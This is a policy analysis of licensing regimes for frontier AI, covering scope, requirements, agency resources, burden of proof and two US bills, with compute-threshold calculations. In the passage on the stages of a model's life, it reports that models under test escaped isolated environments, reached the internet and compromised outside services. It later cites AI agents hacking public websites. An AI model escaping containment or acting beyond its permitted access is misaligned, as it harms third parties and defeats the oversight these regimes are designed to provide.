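# Designing a Licence for Frontier AI: Scope, Requirements, Resources and Implementation

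## What a frontier AI licence is and what has to be decided

A frontier AI licence is legally required government permission to train, use or release one of the most capable AI models. The government attaches conditions, such as safety tests or protection against theft, and can withdraw the licence if the holder breaks them. "Frontier" refers to general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, such as those behind the leading chatbots and coding agents, and excludes the many smaller systems. Airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks already operate under similar permissions.

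The proposal to license frontier AI models gained ground in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, argued that governments might need to license the release of these models and perhaps their development. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a framework that called for a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Congress has not enacted one. According to the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the United States in December 2026 has a voluntary accord, which six technology chief executives signed with President Trump in September, and several competing bills but no consensus; the nearest thing to a working licence was an export licence that the government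 imposed on two Anthropic models in June.

### Licences and their alternatives

The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) distinguishes licensing, registration and certification. A physician cannot lawfully treat patients without a licence. A building contractor may only have to register, which means giving the state a name, an address and a list of services, with no proof of skill. A "Certified Medical Assistant" has met the requirements of a private association, and nobody else may use the title, but people without it may do the same work. Officials can use registration to see who is active, and employers can use certification to see who has met a standard, but only licensing lets an official judge an applicant unfit and keep that person out of the occupation.

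A scheme's name is not a reliable guide to whether it is a licence. The National Governors Association points out that a "certified nurse aide" must hold the certificate to work in a nursing facility, so the certificate is really a licence. The US *Administrative Procedure Act* defines "license" to include registrations, charters and even statutory exemptions. Blumenthal and Hawley wrote that companies should "register", but they proposed licences conditional on risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting, with audits of companies that apply. A scheme is in effect a licence if an official can refuse permission and going ahead anyway is then unlawful.

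Liability applies after harm has occurred. When a chemical plant explodes, the victims can claim against the owner, and insurance, bonds or compensation funds help to pay them. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, uses that example to argue that liability cannot be enough for frontier AI, because nobody can pay for a catastrophe afterwards. This seems right for the worst harms but much less so for the rest. If a model leaks customer records, a court can assess the damage in money. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted both licences and liability. In their own summary of the white paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether liability could replace regulation in some settings.

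A regulator can also set binding rules and punish whoever breaks them without requiring anyone to apply for a licence first, as financial regulators do with insider trading. Anderljung and colleagues treat this as the milder option and reserve licensing for activities where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate.

Voluntary commitments are the mildest option. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once asked chemical makers to volunteer basic test data on the chemicals they produced in the largest volumes. *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2009), testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, reported that no company had agreed to supply even the minimum data for more than 200 of these chemicals. The September 2026 accord on AI is also voluntary. Its signatories accepted internal and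 external auditors, but a company that abandons these commitments breaks no law.

### The stages of a model's life

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the research institute RAND, sets out the stages at which a licence could apply. The first is hardware, when someone assembles thousands of specialised chips into a computing cluster. The next is training, when a structure of random numbers becomes a capable program by processing enormous amounts of data. The last is deployment, when the developer puts the model to use, whether through a website or by publishing the whole model for anyone to download. Internal use should be a separate stage between training and release, because developers run new models inside the company first. Anderljung and colleagues add that some models may never be released to the public, because the developer uses them to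 make other products to sell.

Smith illustrates the full set of licences with Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. A regulator could instead grant a single licence, either before training, with conditions that last through the model's life, or at release, depending on how safely the developer had trained the model.

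The stage at which a licence is required matters because a model can do damage before it is released. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Smith gives the example of a rival country stealing a newly trained system from a poorly secured computing cluster. A licence required only for release would come too late to prevent this, and the developer may not even have applied for one.

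Theft was the main worry in 2023 and 2024, but models escaping from test environments have since become another. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that four other services were affected. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models got from outside evaluators' test environments into the real systems of other organisations. A release licence would not have applied to these models because they were still in testing. A licence covering internal use would at least have given a regulator grounds to demand better containment beforehand, although it would not prevent mistakes such as the misconfigured test that caused a separate case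 at Meta.

Releasing a model can be irreversible. If a developer publishes the weights, revoking its licence a month later does not delete the copies other people have downloaded. The power to revoke is much of the purpose of a licence, and it depends on the developer keeping the model on its own servers.

All this argues for requiring a licence before training, and other fields have precedents for such early controls. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, follow handling rules and accept inspections. But a training licence can assess only the developer, including its security, incident record and plan for assessing risk, because the model does not exist yet and, as Anderljung and colleagues stress, its capabilities cannot be reliably predicted.

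*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approval regulation, would require two approvals. The regulator first approves a plan for safe and secure training. During training, the regulator works out which requirements the model must meet before release, and the developer designs experiments to show compliance. The regulator then decides whether to permit deployment in a specified setting, with monitoring afterwards. The order is sensible, but a company must commit what may be hundreds of millions of dollars before it knows exactly which tests its model has to pass.

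The most far-reaching bill now before Congress would also regulate AI before release. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026 to ban artificial superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

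### Four choices

Smith argues that whether any of these arrangements works depends heavily on the scope of the rules, their specific requirements, the resources behind them and how officials implement them. He warns that loopholes, underspecified requirements or an ineffective, technically incompetent agency could leave critical gaps, while extensive burdens and overly broad restrictions could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies or needlessly halt progress.

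A licensing regime can be too lax and too strict at the same time. If a rule is underspecified, a large company can hire people to negotiate what it means, while a new entrant has to guess. The vagueness may therefore let a dangerous model through and also protect incumbents. Smith bases this argument on how AI companies build their models and does not test it against working regimes, so it remains unclear how often each failure happens in practice.

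The scope of a licence determines which developers, models and activities need one. Blumenthal and Hawley defined it by example: "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)", along with models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. GPT-4 was a leading model in 2023, and far more models would fit their description today. The Sanders-Casar bill would instead let the head of the new department define "advanced" AI and revise the definition as the technology changes, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. A third proposal, from Representative Pramila Jayapal, would make AI companies obtain a federal charter, as national banks do, with Congress approving any company worth $1 billion or more. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*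 (2026) notes that the proposal does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a cloud provider that also builds models would need a charter. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulator to use, and suggested starting with models trained on a very large amount of computing power.

Requirements are what the licence holder must do. Smith proposes conditions on information security, evaluation (structured tests of what a model can do, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) and monitoring after release. These headings are reasonable but not yet specific enough to be rules. He would also make a deployment licence depend on "demonstrating that a model would behave in a safe manner", though he describes the science of evaluation as very much in its infancy. A careful developer could not tell from the quoted condition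 when it had done enough, so the condition comes close to the underspecification Smith himself warns about.

The third choice is how to fund, staff and equip the licensing body. Most expertise in machine learning is in industry and universities, and Smith wants the body to have its own technical staff and enough computing power to run experiments. Anderljung and colleagues argue that an agency that knows much less than the companies is more exposed to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. They suggest several remedies, including a waiting period before former officials may work for a regulated company. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework has strong conflict-of-interest rules for staff but no provision for funding. Jayapal would raise the money through charter fees.

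Implementation covers everything that happens once the law is in force, starting with which agency runs the scheme. Smith finds no ideal choice among the Commerce Department, which has experience with export controls and AI testing; the Energy Department, which has national laboratories and experience with nuclear secrets; and a new body. He thinks speed may matter more than any other attribute. Anderljung and colleagues worry about haste, because rules written too early can lock in a poor understanding of the technology, and they want regular, technically informed updates. An agency that decides quickly and keeps revising its tests needs many staff, so implementation depends on the decision about resources.

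### Who has to prove what

Setting the requirements includes choosing a decision standard, which specifies who must show what before the regulator grants, refuses or withdraws a licence. Who carries the burden of proof matters mainly when evidence is thin, because neither side can then prove its case and the side with the burden loses.

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA had to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it (GAO, *Chemical Regulation*, 2007). It also had to make findings about risk or exposure before it could order a company to run tests, so a lack of data about a chemical helped keep it on the market. In more than thirty years, the agency issued rules controlling five existing chemicals out of roughly 80,000 in use (Stephenson, 2009). It spent ten years on a rule to phase out asbestos, a known carcinogen, and in 1991 a federal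 appeals court threw out most of the rule for lack of "substantial evidence".

The European Union's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, moved the burden of proof to companies. A company that wants to use a chemical of very high concern generally has to show that it can control the risks. If it can't, it gets permission only if the benefits outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists.

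The comparison is imperfect because the American law also told the EPA to choose the least burdensome remedy. Bergeson and Engler (2026), in *TSCA Chemical Safety*, count that wording among the worst faults of the original law, which Congress has since overhauled. REACH was also too new in 2009 to have much of a record. The American figures are therefore good evidence of what can happen when the government has to prove danger and lacks data, but weak evidence of how well it works to make companies prove safety instead.

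Licensing schemes differ in who bears the burden of proof. Under the US explosives regulations in the eCFR, the government bears it when an applicant requests a hearing after being refused a first licence. In nuclear proceedings, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Burden of proof* rule normally places it on the applicant. The National Archives text of the Administrative Procedure Act places it on whoever is asking for the order, unless a statute provides otherwise. That would ordinarily be the company for a new licence and the agency for a revocation, so a regulator with doubts is usually in a stronger position before it grants a licence than after.

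Evidence about the safety of frontier AI is likely to stay limited for some time. A test can reveal that a model gives useful help with a weapon, but a clean result may only mean that the testers missed something, and Smith notes that even leading developers discover new capabilities and safety problems after release. When a clean result leaves such doubts, a regulator that must be convinced of safety refuses the licence, while one that must prove danger has to allow the model's release. If no amount of testing could convince the first regulator, its licence is effectively a ban. A usable standard has to state how much evidence is enough and what happens if the regulator misses its deadline.

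The eight cases below are laws, bills, regulators and one licence that was imposed. Some are not strictly licences, but each shows at least one of these choices being made.

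## The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a complete licensing law on paper

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is model legislation, a complete draft bill that an outside group writes in the hope that a member of Congress will introduce it. The Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy organisation in Washington, announced it on 9 April in a *Release* (2024). It is more detailed than the principles for a licence that Blumenthal and Hawley had set out, and includes definitions, permits, a new agency, criminal penalties and emergency powers. Because it never took effect, it provides no evidence of how a licence performs, but it does show how much its drafters could settle in a statute and how much they had to leave to officials.

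Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, went through the bill section by section in *RTFB* and quoted much of its wording. Mowshowitz complained about vagueness, although he favours permits for dangerous models and thought the draft was serious work.

### Risk tiers and permits

The bill sorts AI systems into four tiers according to the security risks they could pose. A system starts out as low-concern, with no duties for its developer, if its final training run used fewer than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the calculations done in training). At or above that amount, it is medium-concern, and the developer must register a training plan that gives the purpose, location and maximum computing power, then test the model every month. If the model scores 80% on any of a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, the developer must stop training because the model is now high-concern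 and needs permits. Compute thresholds have long been disputed, and Mowshowitz thought 10^24 too low.

A system is also high-concern if its capabilities are "at or very near the frontier of AI development". This wording won't go out of date, but it makes a company's legal position depend on its competitors. A developer could be unsure whether its model needs a permit because a rival may have a better system it has not announced.

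The bill leaves most of the detail of its top tier, "extremely high-concern", to the agency, which would have 12 months to define the tier and 30 months to write the requirements for deployment. The questions it would have to consider include whether the developer has mathematical proofs that the system is safely aligned, and whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz expects the answer to nearly all of these questions to be no for any system that belongs in the tier. If so, the tier amounts to a ban, and Congress would be voting for it before the agency had defined which systems it covers.

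The President would appoint the head of the new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and the Senate would confirm the choice. Senior staff could not own AI stocks, have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving the agency. The agency could hire faster than other federal bodies and pay 150% of the normal salary for many posts. Jules Robins, a reader quoted by Mowshowitz, welcomed a provision that would give another official legal standing to object when the head is not cautious enough.

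A high-concern system needs four kinds of permit. The table gives what each would cover and what the agency would assess, following Mowshowitz.

| Permit | What it covers | What the agency assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One specific collection of machines | Checks on customers' identities, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
| Training | One system, with the features declared in advance | Maximum intended capabilities and why they are safe, a theory predicting how capabilities will develop, plans for halting, compute budget, protection against escape |
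| Model weights | Possession of one set of weights | Customers' identities, protection against theft, limits on access, how dangerous the weights are |
| Deployment | The final version, for a specific set of users | Evidence of alignment, traceability, monitoring and shutdown, control of later modifications, danger of self-replication or of speeding up AI research, help with biological weapons or hacking |

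Systems already in existence would benefit from a grandfather clause. Applicants would pay a fee, but the bill does not set the amount, and it exempts research, open-source projects and anything on the fast track. (User fees can fund much of a regulator's work, as they do in drug approval.)

The fast track is for specialised systems that are probably harmless. The developer fills in a form of less than two pages. The bill's examples include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote in the magazine Reason that the agency would govern everything "from weather forecasting to weapons". Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's director, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill explicitly exempts weather models. Green-Lowe is much closer to the truth. The fast track is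 not quite an exemption, since it still requires a form, but most weather models would fall below the compute threshold and need no form.

Purpose may be the wrong test for the fast track, because a developer can describe a powerful general model as a search engine. Mowshowitz would judge a system by what it can do, regardless of its intended use, and this seems right for anything trained at frontier scale.

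### What an applicant has to prove

To deploy a model, a developer would have to offer evidence that the model is "robustly aligned" under plausible conditions. This roughly means that the model keeps doing what its developers intend when circumstances change. A panel would score this evidence along with the rest of the application. The agency would set the scoring rules and the standard for passing, and update the criteria at least once a year. It could also require precautions such as outside audits, limits on compute or liability insurance.

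A developer could not tell from the bill whether it would get a permit. Some of this uncertainty would end once the agency published its scoring rules, because a company applying for a hardware permit could then probably hire a security firm, compare its defences with the rules and make a good guess. Alignment is different because no accepted test for it exists. A developer might run a million test conversations without finding a serious failure, and the panel could still ask what happens when the model has access to a bank's computers for a month. The word "robustly" does not establish whether that is a plausible condition.

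Scoring adds to the uncertainty. The agency has yet to choose the weights, so it is unclear whether a company with weak evidence of alignment could make up the points with an excellent plan for monitoring and shutdown. The panel would also consider the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that nobody is entitled to a permit merely for following the rules.

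Three judges, picked at random and helped by private technical evaluators, would decide each application, so the result would also depend partly on chance. Suppose 60% of the agency's judges would approve a particular application. If panels decide by majority, a random panel would approve it about 65% of the time and refuse it about 35% of the time. A refused applicant could go to a fixed appeal board, which may reconsider the whole case, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz objects that this gives companies several attempts when the main priority should be to avoid approving a dangerous model. But with a standard this loose, the appeal board may be the only source of consistency, because the same members would hear every appeal.

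The bill puts the burden of proof on the applicant and makes requirements easier to tighten than to relax. If the agency leaves out one of the listed precautions, it has to explain why. Each year it must check whether the thresholds for high-concern systems are adequate, but it does not have to check whether they are still necessary. If it makes a definition or scoring criterion stricter, a court could set the change aside only on "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so poses no major security risk, or that the agency exceeded its authority. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *RTFB* called the rulemaking section a one-way ratchet and said that regulation does not usually work like this.

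The case for so much discretion is that detailed rules go out of date and invite evasion. Mowshowitz argues that if officials may not ask whether a company is acting in bad faith, the written rules have to be much stricter for everybody. This reasonably supports a broad standard for alignment, where the science is unsettled, but it is a weak reason to score protection against theft rather than require it, as Congress could have done.

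### One developer's route through the permits

A hypothetical company, Tarn AI, plans to build a cluster of 20,000 chips and train a model to compete with the best available. It expects the model to be high-concern from the start.

Tarn first applies for a hardware permit. The bill gives three judges 60 days to decide, and the permit covers only this cluster. If Tarn adds 5,000 chips in the spring, it probably has to apply again, because the permit does not cover a substantial change. The agency would decide whether replacing failed chips with faster ones is "substantial".

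The training permit requires Tarn to state the most capable system it intends to build and to give a theory of how the capabilities will develop. Anderljung and colleagues held in their 2023 white paper that nobody can reliably predict this. The forecast may still be useful, because a wrong one serves as a warning. If the model turns out much better at hacking than Tarn predicted, Tarn's plan must provide for telling the government and dealing with the discrepancy, possibly by stopping the run.

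Tarn's engineers decide, halfway through, to let the model browse the web, but the permit covers only the features in the original application. Mowshowitz could not work out what counts as a feature or where the model ends and the surrounding software begins. Clearer drafting would not fully solve this problem, because powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. This is one reason the Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers the single model a poor target for regulation.

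When training ends, Tarn needs a permit to possess the model's weights. The permit covers only those weights, but developers often adjust a model after training, sometimes every few weeks, and each adjustment produces new weights. If the agency treated every adjustment as a substantial change, Tarn could wait up to 60 days for permission to keep weights it had already replaced. A sensible agency would let small updates through without a full review, but the bill doesn't require it to.

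Tarn now gives the model to 400 of its own engineers, who use it to write code for the next model. This may need a deployment permit, because such a permit is for "a specific set of users", in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, and 400 employees could be such a set. The bill also makes it a misdemeanour to use or improve a frontier model without a permit, so Tarn cannot treat internal use as outside the law. But if the agency decided that a weights permit was enough, it would have assessed theft and access but not the model's alignment or its potential to speed up AI research, which come under the deployment permit.

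Tarn certainly needs a deployment permit for public release, and must apply again if it substantially changes the model or who uses it. If the four reviews run one after another and each takes the full 60 days, the process takes eight months, not counting any appeal. The drafters allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the capacity to decide on time.

Tarn might prefer to publish the weights, but it could not then trace users, prevent modifications or shut the model down. By Mowshowitz's count, an open model is bound to fail five of the eight deployment criteria. Yet the bill also forbids automatic refusals and requires the agency to weigh the benefits of open development fairly. These provisions conflict with the criteria, so Tarn's lawyers could not responsibly advise it either way.

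If Tarn trained the model after a refusal, or knowingly broke a condition, the people responsible would commit a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying for a permit is only a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year. Mowshowitz disliked this difference, with reason, because it gives a company that expects a refusal an incentive not to apply.

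Emergency powers cover dangers that come to light later. The President could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. The government could then suspend permits, seize weights, restrict access to hardware or halt all frontier AI work. Chilson said the powers last six months, but Green-Lowe answered that they lapse after two months unless the President approves, which implies that the agency could act before the President does. These powers would work quickly against a model on Tarn's own servers, but not against published weights.

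### Internal use

It is unclear whether the bill covers Tarn's internal use. A licence required only for release would not cover it, so a company that kept its strongest model in-house would never have to apply.

Some federal bills define deployment in a way that excludes a developer's internal use of its models. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a separate bill in Congress, defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so use by the company's own employees doesn't count, however capable the model. A licence that used this definition would come too late for thefts and escapes before release. It would also miss the use of a model to build its successor, which involves no customers and might be the most consequential use of all.

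A release licence might widen the gap. If a company needs eight months of reviews to release a model but none to use it internally, it has a reason to keep its best model in-house and sell what the model produces, such as software or drug designs. The regulator would then see the weaker models and know little about the strongest.

Licensing internal use is difficult because the law must define when that use starts. Engineers try out a model throughout training, and requiring a new permit for each trial would halt the work. Internal use might instead be defined as starting when staff outside the testing team begin to use the model, or when it can act on the company's real systems. The agency could write the conditions into the training permit, so that the developer would not have to wait for another one. The bill does not clearly permit either reading, although its rubric for training does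 include protection against escape.

Requiring reports is a milder approach than licensing. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use, according to her office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). The government would learn from a report that a dangerous model exists, but the report would not by itself give an official the power to block it.

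### Two designs that chose differently

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes three licences. Developers would need one to train a model using more than 10^25 FLOP, data centres and cloud providers would need another to operate above 10^17 FLOP per second, and the third would cover applications. A company can tell from its own records whether it exceeds either compute threshold, but not whether it is "near the frontier".

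ControlAI's limit for data centres is also cautious. A data centre running exactly at the limit would take more than three years to perform 10^25 operations, so the compute licence would apply to many sites that could not train a licensed model in a reasonable time. The same data centre could reach the Center's figure of 10^24 in about four months.

ControlAI's requirements for applicants are less exact. Applicants must submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system whose risks are unacceptable. ControlAI's British version requires these plans to match commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul, so applicants at least have a published text to work from.

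*Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal with two approvals, handles the uncertainty by setting the requirements for release during training. By the end of training, Tarn would have spent most of the money, but it would have known what it had to demonstrate. The Center's bill does not guarantee applicants that knowledge, and the criteria it gives them at the beginning are too general to plan around. For a model with unpredictable abilities, tests fitted to that model are probably worth the late notice, provided the regulator cannot keep adding to them.

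### Objections to licensing as such

Better drafting would fix many of these problems. Other objections apply to any licence for frontier AI, however well written.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that licensing is neither feasible nor effective. Feasibility depends on whether officials can find the people who train dangerous models. The bill relies on large clusters being visible, and Robins warned that developers may learn to train frontier models on scattered machines without amassing specialised chips. Mowshowitz replied that this would be inefficient and difficult to scale for some time, but admitted that every option would get worse if governments could no longer track computing power. His reply is reasonable for now, but it gives no reason to expect the licence to work indefinitely.

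The licence's effectiveness depends partly on other countries. A commenter on *RTFB* pointed out that an American permit does nothing about a laboratory abroad, and asked where the bill's plan for diplomacy was. The bill addresses the problem only through a deployment criterion about preventing use in places without adequate safety laws, which covers American models used abroad but not foreign models entering the United States. A domestic licence can still prevent accidents at domestic companies and delay the spread of a dangerous capability while others prepare. How much this helps depends on how far ahead those companies are, and the critics are right that it cannot replace an international agreement.

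Neel Guha and colleagues, legal and technical scholars, doubted that regulators have the technical and institutional means to license AI. The budget of the US testing centre, the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models, supports their doubt. IFP, a think tank, put the centre's operating budget at $15 million and estimated that the centre would need at least $84 million a year for the work that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave it. A licensing agency would also have to decide applications and defend its decisions in court.

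The Center proposed to address this with higher pay, faster hiring and private evaluators. But its conflict-of-interest rules would make hiring harder, because they bar anyone who has worked at a frontier lab in the past three years from senior posts, and these are the people most likely to understand a frontier training run. An experienced political organiser whom Mowshowitz consulted praised the drafting but considered a new agency a serious mistake, because an existing one would already have staff and enforcement procedures. The lack of resources is a reason to fund the regulator before permits become compulsory. It is an argument against licensing only if Congress won't provide the money, which the testing centre's budget gives some reason to fear.

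The third general objection is that licences protect incumbents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI openly backed licensing in 2023, and a leading company's support for barriers to entry arouses suspicion. The usual reply is that small companies fall below the threshold and don't need a permit, but this protects a start-up only until it becomes good enough to compete. At that point the Center's bill would score its resources and reputation against those of companies with hundreds of lawyers. Mowshowitz feared that these factors could lock out newcomers, or let an administration refuse a permit to someone it disliked. Dropping reputation from the criteria and publishing fixed security requirements would meet much of this objection. The cost of the evaluations would remain, and it is a heavier burden for a small firm.

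In Reason, Chilson called the bill "shocking in its authoritarianism" and said that the agency could attach arbitrary conditions to permits. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considered it an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking or publishing. Green-Lowe's letter corrects Chilson on weather models, fees for open-source projects and the length of an emergency. It does not address the agency's discretion over permit conditions, which was the stronger part of the criticism.

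### What became of the bill

The Center had posted the draft on its website by March 2024. Its page *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) presented the draft as matching one part of a 284-page action plan by the consultancy Gladstone AI. By the April announcement, the Center's staff had held about 80 meetings on Capitol Hill, but no member of Congress had agreed to sponsor the bill. In July the Center turned to smaller measures on cybersecurity, emergency preparedness and whistleblowers. *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) cited a short congressional calendar and the coming election as obstacles to major legislation.

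A rewritten version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, appeared the following April. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), it exempted developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. This is closer to an entity-based trigger, which depends on the company rather than a single model. It is far easier to apply than "near the frontier", although developers would still need to know over what period to count their spending. Independent auditors would certify a system's safeguards before deployment, and a new federal office would review the audits and could demand more. Moving the technical work outside government eases the shortage of government experts, but makes the result depend on the auditors' competence and independence.

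On its page *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center admitted that the new version was ambitious by the standards of Congress, but described it as "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity. It also offered to help any office that wanted to use only a small part of it. Soon afterwards Green-Lowe appealed for donations, writing that the Center would have to close within 30 days unless it received new money. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Center shut down for lack of funding.

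## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act and the use of computing power to set scope

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework had called for licences, introduced a more modest bill on 29 September 2025. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and require the developers of the largest models to take part. The bill sets a single threshold, covering any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whereas the Center for AI Policy had drafted four risk tiers.

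### What developers would have to do

The Energy Secretary would have 90 days to set up the programme, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Testers would try to break each model's safeguards, look for deception or loss of control, and send the developer a report on the risks. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. If setting up the programme took the full 90 days, the plan could draw on at most nine months of testing.

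The bill is mainly a way of gathering evidence for a later law. Senator Hawley's office said in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) that the bill aims to make Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks".

On request, a developer would hand over the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs the model, and details of its training. A thief would need little else to copy the model. The bill calls for classified testing but sets no rules for how the department must store what it receives.

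A developer that refuses to comply would pay at least $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year, and the bill sets no maximum. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so even the minimum fine would be a serious expense.

The duty to take part can begin early, because the bill counts anyone who takes steps to start a training run as a developer. The department could ask for the weights of a model that a company so far uses only in-house, if the company is building it for commerce. But the bill's ban on deployment applies only to giving access outside the developer's custody, so the department could examine such a model but would have no power to stop the company's own staff from using it.

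### No test result bars a release

The bill forbids a developer to release a covered model unless it takes part in the programme and supplies the requested materials. It names no score, finding or level of risk that would bar a release. If testers found that a model gives expert help with making a nerve agent, they would have to put this in their report and could recommend precautions, but a developer that had taken part and supplied the materials could still release the model immediately. The bill contains no safety criteria for release, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model would first have to meet its "required safety criteria".

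This is not a licence, because no official can refuse permission. The blog Chemical Facility Security News, in its *Review* (2025), nevertheless called it a de facto regulatory scheme because of the compulsory disclosure and the fine, and expected it to become active regulation. That description has some merit, because the bill doesn't define "participate" or set the department a deadline for finishing its tests, so it is unclear whether a developer must wait for them to finish. An official who disliked a model could keep asking for more documents. A department without enough testers might instead ask for nothing, in which case every developer would comply automatically. The second outcome seems more likely, since the blog points out that the bill provides no new funding.

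A later House bill does link the review to release. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would generally require a developer to follow the National Security Agency's recommendations before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could proceed with the release.

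The senators had a reasonable case for leaving the standard open. Nobody had a reliable test for loss of control in 2025, and a year of compulsory testing might have produced a better rule than Congress could write in advance. The bill's definitions show how hard it is to write such a rule. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. So broad a definition does little harm while the only consequence is an entry in a report, but it would be useless as a ground for refusing a release. While the standard remained open, however, the government could know that a model was dangerous and have no power under the bill to keep it off the market.

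The bill has not become law. In June 2026 the tracking site LegisLetter, on its page *S. 2938*, still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the sponsors pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September, citing AI agents that had hacked public websites. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the senators will have to reintroduce it.

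### Counting to 10^26

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and puts whoever exceeds the value under more scrutiny. For training compute, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of text it processes in training). For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only the part in use.

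Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used to train models, estimates from the model's size and the amount of training data that its training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens under the formula.

Suppose that Tarn AI, the hypothetical company from the previous section, trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 31 trillion tokens:

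6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.1 × 10^13) = 9.3 × 10^25

This is 7% below the bill's threshold. But Tarn then trains the model further, to follow instructions and to reason through problems by trial and error. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in July 2025 that such later training took 10 to 20% of a model's total training compute, and that many observers expected the share to grow. At 10%, Tarn's total is 9.3 × 10^25 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.03 × 10^26, and at 20% it is about 1.16 × 10^26. The law therefore covers Tarn only if it counts both stages of training.

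The bill does not settle which is right. The more natural reading of its words "trained using" is that all training counts. But it defines "computing power" to include the resources used to "validate, deploy, and run" models, so a lawyer could argue that testing counts as well.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list several more questions of this kind. Large training runs often crash, and engineers restart them from a saved copy. If Tarn had to repeat 8% of its first stage, counting the repeated work would push it over the threshold. It is also unclear whether a developer should count the computing another model used to write practice problems for the new one, or the computing used in an experiment that failed to improve the model. A model that kept learning from its customers could cross the threshold months after release, without anyone deciding to start a new training run.

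A regulator could answer all of these questions in a page of definitions, but would have to revise them as training methods changed. Evasion is harder to deal with. Tarn could cut its training text from 31 trillion tokens to 26 trillion, spend 20% of its compute on later training and still finish below 10^26, probably with only a slightly weaker model.

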